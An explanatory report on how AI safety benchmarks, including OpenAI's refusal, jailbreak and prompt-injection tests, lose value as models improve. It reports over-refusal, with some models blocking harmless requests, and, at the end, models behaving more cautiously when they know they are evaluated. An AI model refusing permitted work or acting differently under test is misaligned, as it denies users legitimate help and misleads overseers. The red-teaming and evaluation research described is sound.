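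The organizers published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. On a test set of these attacks, the attack success rate would be 100 per cent for the Qwen model and zero for every closed model, although participants had broken all the closed models with other attacks. The 95 attacks do not show how often attacks transfer, because the organizers released only ones that had failed to transfer to the closed models. Some approaches in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

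The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find. The success rates measure fresh attacks imperfectly, because participants could switch between models and reuse what had worked on another, and they did not spend equal effort on each model.

### Why size may not be enough

Of the three possible causes of a rising score, Ganguli and colleagues' results leave only training on the failures. Replacing the adversary played no part, because nobody selected the attacks based on another model's failures. Scale alone had no visible effect, since the plain model was no harder to attack with nineteen times as many parameters. The preference model had learned from attacks on the prompted model, and size seemed to help only with that training.

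On the language tests, size alone can help, as it did for the two OLMo models on ANLI. Pretraining on more text with more parameters teaches a model more about what follows from a passage. It does much less to teach the model to refuse requests, because a model trained only to predict text tends to continue a harmful conversation as readily as a harmless one. Developers have to train refusal deliberately, so growth in model size alone does not necessarily make a stored set of attacks less useful.

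The flat lines from 2022 are not conclusive evidence for this. GPT-3's scores on ANLI were also flat up to 13 billion parameters, but scores on that test later rose. A plain model far larger than 52 billion parameters might behave differently, though people rarely use models that large without safety training.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested fresh attacks across more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the same holds for people, the crowd workers of 2022 may have been so much more capable than the models of all three sizes that differences between the models hardly mattered. It would also mean that stored attacks can become less effective as targets improve, because the attacker's skill is fixed when the attacks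 are collected. But developers train most released chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the more capable ones may have had better safety training, so the drop doesn't show that capability alone produces refusal.

### Which safety tests track capability

If refusal depends on training more than on ability, scores on refusal tests should be only loosely related to general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship for a wide range of safety tests. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

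They first took scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and put them all on the same scale. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is

capability(i) = w₁z(i,1) + w₂z(i,2) + … + w₁₂z(i,12),

where z(i,j) is the model's standardized score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number captured 71 per cent of the variation across the twelve benchmarks. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the capability score and each safety score. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

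The table shows some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Correct inference labels | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgements | 0.82 | 0.82 |
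| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| AdvGLUE | Correct answers to altered language questions | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting the request | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Two machine-generated jailbreak sets | Resisting the request | −0.43 and −0.28 | −0.23 and −0.09 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

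For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. ANLI, which Ren and colleagues include as a test of robustness to attack, is therefore as good a measure of general capability as most capability benchmarks. About half of the safety tests they examined correlated closely with capability.

Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed adversarial tests may track capability more than "dynamic" attacks do. This fits their image results, where the attack is computed afresh for each model, but it does not explain the language results, because all three jailbreak sets replay stored attacks on every model. ANLI and the jailbreak sets are both fixed and adversarial, but a model passes ANLI by answering correctly and a jailbreak test by declining to help. The two ethics tests differ in a similar way, since more capable models are better at recognizing moral judgements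 but more prone to agreeing with the user.

The jailbreak correlations are weaker evidence than they may appear in the table. With 26 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.39 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero, and only one of the three does. The models also came in families, which reduces the independent evidence. The correlations may be negative partly because a weak model can fail to produce anything harmful even when it complies with the request. Comparing models from many developers also mixes the effect of capability with each developer's choices about safety training. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not show that a safety test is good.

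The three jailbreak sets seem to measure something in common. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that the three sets gave clearly similar rankings of models, while many of the other tests with little link to capability hardly agreed with one another.

### Studies of newer models

Later studies mostly support the distinction between answering and refusing. In the broadest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models, ranging from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other tests of the same kind, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. Refusal tests were an exception. Models that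 scored higher on them tended to score lower on tests of over-refusal, which penalize a model for turning down harmless requests. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

One of the refusal tests asks models to choose the safe option from a list instead of writing a reply. Its rankings resembled those of multiple-choice capability tests, with correlations of about 0.5 with two reasoning tests. Picking out the safe answer depends partly on ability. Scoring may also explain some of the apparent independence of refusal from capability, because most refusal tests use a language model as the judge, and Desai and colleagues found that tests with such a judge resemble each other whatever they are meant to measure.

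Training can break the correlation between a model's capability and its score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. In the 2024 data, more capable models almost always scored higher. But when Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 questions, it refused 666 of them. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so the score presumably understates what the model knows.

Three other studies found weak relationships between capability and safe behaviour:

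- *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities when they work as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on a general chatbot leaderboard.
- In the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to attack. With 13 models, they could have detected only a strong one.
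- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared resistance to jailbreaks with scores on MMLU and GPQA. The correlation was 0.08 for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 for a larger group of 41.

The last figure is the only possible sign of a positive link on jailbreaks, with an uncertainty range from 0.03 to 0.60. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged 0.26 and varied in sign. The developer's identity mattered more. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for more than half of the variation in the models' jailbreak rankings. This is consistent with resistance depending largely on how a company trains its models, although each developer contributed only a few models.

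Their study also gives a reason to distrust correlations from small groups of models. Two of their safety tests appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

None of these studies includes the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the second half of 2026, so the relationship may have changed since. A refusal test can also stop being useful even if its scores are only weakly linked to capability. Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with three published jailbreaks, and under one of them 11 models refused every request, so that jailbreak could not rank those 11 against each other. No model had a perfect score averaged over all three jailbreaks. OpenAI has replaced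 refusal tests of its own after models got near-perfect scores on them.

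## OpenAI's refusal tests and their replacement

OpenAI publishes a report on safety testing, called a system card, with each major model. Most cards include scores on fixed sets of prompts that ask for content the company forbids, such as harassment or help with a crime. A grading model classifies each response by whether it breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share that do not. A score of 90 per cent means a failure rate, or attack success rate, of 10 per cent.

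### The standard set

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the model scored almost perfectly on the company's standard refusal set, and OpenAI also reported results on a harder "challenge" set. Seven months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, scored 100 per cent in six of the standard set's eight categories and 98.8 per cent in the lowest. OpenAI called the set relatively saturated, said it no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated this notice three weeks later.

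### A replacement built from failures

The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use of OpenAI's products. Most have several turns, and the set covers several languages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Like ANLI, the set is therefore selected for model failures. But the method is closer to picking questions from a pool than to adversarial collection, because the underlying conversations come from ordinary users rather than people paid to fool a model.

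The first published scores compare ChatGPT agent with o3, an earlier model from the same family.

| Category | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| Threatening hate | 74.6% | 89.1% |
| Threatening harassment | 67.2% | 80.3% |
| Personal data | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| Illicit sexual content | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Extremism | 92.0% | 98.9% |
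| Non-violent crime | 73.9% | 82.6% |
| Violent crime | 83.8% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 86.6% | 90.8% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 89.4% | 94.7% |
| Average failure rate (calculated) | 17.7% | 10.0% |

ChatGPT agent failed a little over half as often as o3 on the new set, although OpenAI found the two models equal on the standard set. The standard set may have been too easy to reveal a real difference. Alternatively, o3's failures may have helped decide which conversations went into the new set, which would have put o3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI does not name the models whose failures counted in the cards. But if it had kept only conversations that o3 failed, o3 would have scored near zero instead of 82 per cent, so any selection against o3 in particular must have been mild.

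### Scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the longest series of models, all of which reason before answering. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, date from July 2026. Sol is the largest and Luna is the cheapest to run.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
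| Violent crime | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
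| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Average failure rate (calculated) | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

The average failure rate fell by nearly half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came out a month apart, and then stopped falling. Over the eight months from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell by only a sixth. Without gore, the one category in which OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 models did worse than earlier ones, it fell from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent, a pace that would halve it about every ten months. But most of that drop comes from the hate category, whose scores are not comparable over time, as explained below. Without gore and hate, the rate fell only from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent.

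The newest models do not clearly change this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable public model at its September release, performs as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna perform about as well as the GPT-5.6 models they replace. Fourteen months after introducing Production Benchmarks, OpenAI was still reporting scores on them and had not called them saturated.

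OpenAI also makes "Instant" models, which answer with little or no reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updates released in August, gives their scores. The August versions of Sol and Luna, which OpenAI tested at their lowest reasoning setting, replaced the Instant models in ChatGPT.

| Category | Instant 5.3 | Instant 5.5 at launch | Instant 5.5 after May | Instant 5.5 after June | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
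|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 90.1 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Non-violent crime | 93.4 | 95.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 84.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
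| Sexual content involving minors | 87.2 | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Average failure rate (calculated) | 10.1 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

These scores do not improve steadily either. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor. An update within the same month cut its failure rate by more than half, but the August version of Sol lost some of that gain.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

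Scores in the hate category rose to 100 per cent without any change to the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 86.8 per cent. OpenAI investigated and attributed this score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation. By July the same model scored 100 per cent. GPT-5.5 Instant went from 82.7 per cent in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, to 100 in August, and GPT-5.3 Instant went from 90.4 to 100.

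The grader marked acceptable responses to the translation requests as failures, which is the safety-test equivalent of a label error. Selecting conversations that models fail would make such errors more common in the test set, as similar selection did in Humanity's Last Exam. The translation requests may have accounted for nearly all the recorded failures in one category.

OpenAI does not seem to have corrected the older models' scores to match. It says that the figures for earlier models come from recent versions, but the July scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to April's, to three decimal places, in every category the two cards share. According to the July card, OpenAI also merged its harassment test into the hate test. GPT-5.1 had scored only 70.6 per cent on the separate harassment test, so its merged score should have been lower than its old hate score, but the two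 are the same.

The percentages are another sign that the older and newer hate scores come from different test sets. The newer scores below 100 per cent, 98.2 and 96.5, correspond to passing 56 and 55 of 57 conversations. No whole number of passes out of 57 gives the older scores of 80.8, 92.7 or 94.3. The apparent rise on hate from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 may therefore have nothing to do with the models.

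The same reasoning suggests that some categories are small. All the extremism scores since GPT-5.1 fit a set of 53 conversations, and the reasoning models' gore scores fit a set of 65. The fall in extremism from 100 to 92.5 per cent would then amount to a difference of four conversations. ChatGPT agent's extremism score of 98.9 per cent does not fit a set of 53, so OpenAI probably changed that category after July 2025, unless it averaged several answers per conversation at first. With sets this small, a model's average over the eight categories probably has a standard error of about one point, and most of the differences since GPT-5.2 are not much larger than that.

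Scores also change when OpenAI retests the same model. Between the April and July cards, GPT-5.5's scores fell by 3.9 points on violent crime, 4.2 on self-harm and 4.6 on gore. OpenAI may have tested a slightly different version of the model, and it warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The September card measures a "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. In *GPT-5.6*, the independent commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that such changes make many measurements incompatible with those in past cards.

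### Training on the same kinds of failure

OpenAI uses its test results to decide what to train next, so a rising score partly reflects work on the problems the test contains. When GPT-5's faster version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, OpenAI said it would improve all categories, especially those two. It credited the same model's gains on criminal requests to a new training method, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within policy. Earlier training had taught models either to comply or to refuse.

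The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant is probably an example of targeted training. When the model launched on 4 May, OpenAI reported that it did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and sexual content. After the update, the failure rate fell from 16.4 to 1.1 per cent on sexual content, and from 17.1 to 0.9 per cent on sexual content involving minors. A larger model is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the change came within weeks and the product kept its name. Replacing the adversary model cannot explain it either, unless OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 Instant's failures to the test set. OpenAI built the set months before that model existed, so the original set put it at no special disadvantage.

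Tests for users under 18 show a similar change. The August card introduced these tests, which also contain difficult examples from real use. OpenAI says it trains its models for teenage users on additional safety data. On eating disorders, the score rose from 63.5 per cent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 80.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Model size seems to matter little on Production Benchmarks. The three GPT-5.6 models offer the cleanest comparison because they came out together. Sol, the largest, has the lowest average failure rate, at 7.0 per cent against 7.9 for Luna, but only because of the gore category. Across the other seven categories, Sol has the highest average, at 3.8 per cent against 2.5 for Terra and 3.1 for Luna. These gaps are too small to mean much. Anthropic similarly found that larger models without safety training were no harder to attack than smaller ones, although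 all three GPT-5.6 models had safety training.

### The same models on ordinary traffic

Since March 2026 OpenAI has also estimated how often its models' replies violate its policies in ordinary use. Before releasing a model, it samples recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, deletes the last reply in each, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the replacements for violations with an automatic labeller. Nobody selects the conversations for difficulty, so this test is the closest to natural sampling in these cards.

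The failure rates are hundreds of times lower than on Production Benchmarks. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 0.047 per cent of replies would violate its harassment policy, compared with 21 per cent on the harassment part of the challenging set. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.056 and 17.8 per cent. OpenAI says in each of the 2026 cards that the challenging set was never meant to show how often users see harmful replies.

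The low rates also explain why a developer would want a test selected on failures. OpenAI expects GPT-5.6 Sol to break the harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. In a sample of 100,000 replies, a new model with half that rate would produce four or five violations, and the difference could easily be chance. On a test with a failure rate of 10 per cent, a thousand conversations would be enough to detect that the rate had halved.

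Most of the apparent fall in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably came from a change in OpenAI's measurement method. The reported rate in ordinary traffic fell from 56 to 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies in three months, but when OpenAI ran both models through the new method, harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly.

That direct comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is the best check on whether results on the two kinds of test move together. Overall they do, since OpenAI forecast about the same rate of violations in ordinary traffic for both models, and their average failure rates on Production Benchmarks were 6.9 and 7.0 per cent. The match is weaker within categories. Violations involving sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies in ordinary traffic, while the score on the challenging set improved slightly. Poor responses about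 mental health became less common in ordinary traffic, and the self-harm score on the challenging set improved too. Both changes in traffic passed only a lenient significance test that didn't correct for the number of categories, so one of them could be due to chance.

Two other comparisons of test scores with live trials had different results. GPT-5's faster version scored 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o on a fixed test of sycophancy. In early live trials, OpenAI measured a fall in sycophancy of 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones, so the fixed test result was close to the real change. In August 2026, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced on simulated conversations about self-harm, scoring 90.1 per cent against 96.7, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in live trials. The simulations use difficult cases that earlier models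 had handled poorly, and such cases may be too rare in real use for a live trial to detect.

Comparing two models with nearly equal scores cannot establish whether selecting test cases that models failed changes the slope of the curve. Testing this would require making the same traffic forecast, with one method, for a series of models whose failure rates clearly differ.

### Retired tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection

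OpenAI has also replaced tests in which an attacker tries to defeat the model's safety training. Until early 2026, it used a test based on StrongReject, which inserts a known jailbreak into a forbidden request. In August 2025, GPT-5's reasoning version scored 99.5 to 99.9 per cent on the test's four categories. Before launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI switched to longer conversations in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies.

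The new test also has a stricter scoring rule. An attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If a model resists each attempt with probability p and the attempts are independent, it resists n attempts with probability

pⁿ.

If a model must resist every attempt in a series to pass, one that resists 99 per cent of single attempts would withstand a series of 100 only 37 per cent of the time. Changing the scoring rule can therefore leave plenty of room for improvement on a nearly saturated test, even if the attacks are no stronger. The drawback is that results are noisier, because a single mistake by the grader can turn a pass into a fail. OpenAI calls its results in the GPT-5.5 Instant card "directional rather than definitive".

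OpenAI used two fixed tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), one with attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, and one with stronger attacks through search results and other tools. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
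| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and tools | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

On the connector test, the failure rate fell from 35.1 to 2.9 per cent in a single release. On the other test, it halved about every three months. The likely reason, which OpenAI gives in the GPT-5.4 card, is that both tests came from the same data as its training examples, so they do not show how well a model resists new kinds of attack. OpenAI dropped both tests as saturated in September 2026. Over the same eight months, the same models' failure rate on Production Benchmarks fell by only a sixth, so how quickly a test loses value seems to depend heavily on how closely the training resembles it.

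The replacement is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to invent new attacks, but it did not stay difficult for long. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77 per cent of its hidden instructions, and Astra failed against 0.21 per cent. On a related test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of attempts, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so even a model that keeps generating new attacks can become less useful as a test if developers train on them.

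### A stored set of jailbreaks against five models

A fixed set of jailbreaks from the September 2026 card resembles ANLI more than any other test in these cards does. OpenAI had GPT-Red and other attacking models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, then measured how often each model refused to help.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
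| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

On high-risk biology, the score rises by 91.5 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Some of that rise must come from testing a different model, because the attackers designed the prompts to work on earlier ones. OpenAI says it expects the older models to score low for this reason.

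Training also played a part. OpenAI trained Astra on attacks by some of the same attacking models, but half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. Even if all of Astra's failures on high-risk biology were in that half, it would still have refused about 95 per cent of those prompts. Astra therefore did more than learn to recognize one attacker's style. It also did better than earlier models against the multi-turn test's adaptive attackers, which OpenAI had also kept out of training.

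The improvement looks smaller on dangerous biology requests that OpenAI did not select in this way. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with their additional safeguards switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9 per cent. The share that got through fell by about half, whereas on the stored jailbreaks it fell by a factor of 35. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to selection, but the stored set alone would exaggerate the progress. Astra also blocked more harmless requests in SecureBio's test, 4.7 per cent compared with 1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

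All three GPT-6 models are newer than the models the attackers targeted, so they can be compared without a change of adversary. OpenAI trained them on the same types of data. The more capable models resisted more of the biology and violence prompts, with Astra first, then Sol, then Luna. This fits Anthropic's 2022 result that safety training works better in larger models, although OpenAI may not have given the smaller models the same amount of safety training. On the cybersecurity prompts, however, Luna resisted more than Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may occur because it tends to refuse more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

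## What a near-perfect score on an old red-team test still shows

OpenAI stopped reporting several of its safety tests once its models scored close to 100 per cent. Whether such a test is still useful depends on whether a developer wants to rank models, catch regressions (updates that undo earlier safety work) or support a claim that a model is safe to release. The test usually stops being useful for ranking first, because two very safe models produce too few failures to compare. It can still catch regressions long afterwards. A perfect score may have been, from the start, weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

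### Ranking models

Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts, and one fails (responds harmfully) twice as often as the other. The standard error of the gap between their failure rates p and q is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n),

where n is the number of prompts. The table applies this formula to four pairs of models. Its last column gives the number of prompts at which the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95 per cent threshold.

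| Failure rates | Expected failures in 500 prompts | Gap in standard errors | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 100 and 50 | 4.5 | about 100 |
| 10% and 5% | 50 and 25 | 3.0 | about 210 |
| 2% and 1% | 10 and 5 | 1.3 | about 1,130 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | about 11,500 |

In every row, one model is twice as safe as the other, but a test of 500 prompts reliably detects this only in the first two. The test sizes in the last column are too low, because they would reveal the difference only about half the time. A developer would need about 2,300 prompts to detect the difference between 2 and 1 per cent in 80 per cent of comparisons.

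The formula assumes the two models fail independently, but a comparison is more precise when they fail on the same prompts. Even so, if the safer model's five failures were all among the other model's ten, the two would differ on only five prompts. If each of those prompts were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one one time in sixteen, which is too often to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

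Most of the models tested score nearly perfectly on the attacks that Anthropic collected in 2022. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 77 models on 1,000 of these attacks, and 67 models responded safely to more than 95 per cent. On HarmBench, a newer set of 400 harmful requests, 19 of the 77 did so.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that a closer analysis can still separate the models at the top. Item response theory gives each prompt its own version of the S-shaped curve used earlier for whole tests:

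P(safe response) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. On the Anthropic attacks, the 67 high-scoring models have θ values from 1.2 to 6.1.

Much of that range is already visible in the raw scores. One of their examples compares scores of 95.7 and 99.9 per cent. On 1,000 prompts, that is 43 failures against one, a gap of more than six standard errors. The method is much less able to distinguish a model with one failure from a model with three. The information a prompt gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), so a prompt that a model passes 99 per cent of the time gives about 1/25 as much information as a prompt with the same a that it passes half the time.

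A model may also rank high because it refuses often. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the same kind of curve to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. Like Desai and colleagues, they found a trade-off with over-refusal. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with results on a test that rewards answering harmless requests.

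### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea of indistinguishable scores into a saturation index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. The index is close to 1 when sampling error could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when the scores clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

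For a 500-prompt test with a best score of 99 per cent and a fifth-best of 98, the saturation index is 0.93 under the survey's default square-root rule for sampling error, but 0.18 when all 500 prompts are counted. Counting every question in all the surveyed benchmarks left their ranking much the same, but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

The survey covers 60 widely used text benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and factual accuracy. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The index does not depend on how high the scores are, so some of the 29 may have stagnated, with the leading models getting similar scores well below the maximum.

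Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age had only a modest effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. For the same gap in scores, a test with more questions has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.

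Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping the test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests were about equally saturated. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

They also suggest that adversarial design may help a test last, citing Dynabench, which was built to replace its questions as models improved. This remark is qualitative, as none of their six hypotheses compares adversarial with ordinary collection, and they acknowledge that differences in age could explain the pattern.

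### Using transcripts when scores no longer differ

Models that all answer a question correctly may still reach the answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether those differences reveal which models are more capable. The researchers took questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They had a language model compare pairs of transcripts in which newer and older models solved these questions, and used its judgements to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions.

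For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.26 on the study's ability scale, compared with 1.37 when the researchers assigned every new model the average ability of its predecessors. That baseline is weak because new models are usually better than old ones, so a simple upward trend might also have beaten it. The improvement over the baseline was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity.

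Hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions three to four times less accurate in every subject except mathematics. This is a practical obstacle because developers of closed models often do not release the reasoning. Even without the reasoning, though, the coding predictions beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tried.

The method failed on the first reasoning models of early 2025, underestimating their mathematical ability by two to three units on the ability scale. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for non-reasoning models from the same period.

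The study measured capability, not safety, so it does not show whether transcripts of safe responses would predict a model's resistance to new attacks. A one-line refusal presumably gives a judge much less to compare than a solution to a programming task.

### Catching regressions

A test that can no longer rank models can still show that an update has made a model worse. If a model fails 5 of 500 prompts before an update and 15 afterwards, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If it fails 40 afterwards, the gap is more than five. A near-perfect score is a good baseline for this because it has a lot of room to fall.

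Software developers have long kept old failures as tests for the same reason. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a guide for teams that use its coding agent, recommends writing a test for every incident in real use and keeping it permanently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that teams without good tests may discover problems only after release, when fixing one failure creates others. Both guides cover agent reliability in general, but a stored jailbreak can serve the same purpose in safety testing.

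Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded prompts on which every model had the same result, because these cannot help rank models. But a prompt that every model passes is still useful for catching regressions, since a failure on it would be a clear warning.

Regression tests can also be short. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen to suit each model predicted the full score with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using such tests during development to check for changes caused by further training, new system prompts or model compression. They caution that a short test only reproduces the full benchmark's result, and that the same prompts may not stay informative for future models.

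An unchanged total can hide changes in individual responses. Among 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs that could not be distinguished with a 40-prompt test on any of the eight benchmarks. Yet the typical pair among them had different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 prompts. A developer who compares results prompt by prompt will therefore notice changes that don't show up in the total. Some differences will be noise because a model does not always respond the same way to the same prompt. The developer therefore also needs to run the old model more than once.

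A sudden improvement can also be a warning that a model behaves better under test than in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. When the instruction applied to the whole test, a check for unusual patterns of answers caught only 35 per cent of cases, while comparing the model's result on 40 prompts with its earlier results caught 84 per cent. A model trained to hide such behaviour might be harder to catch than one instructed to behave this way.

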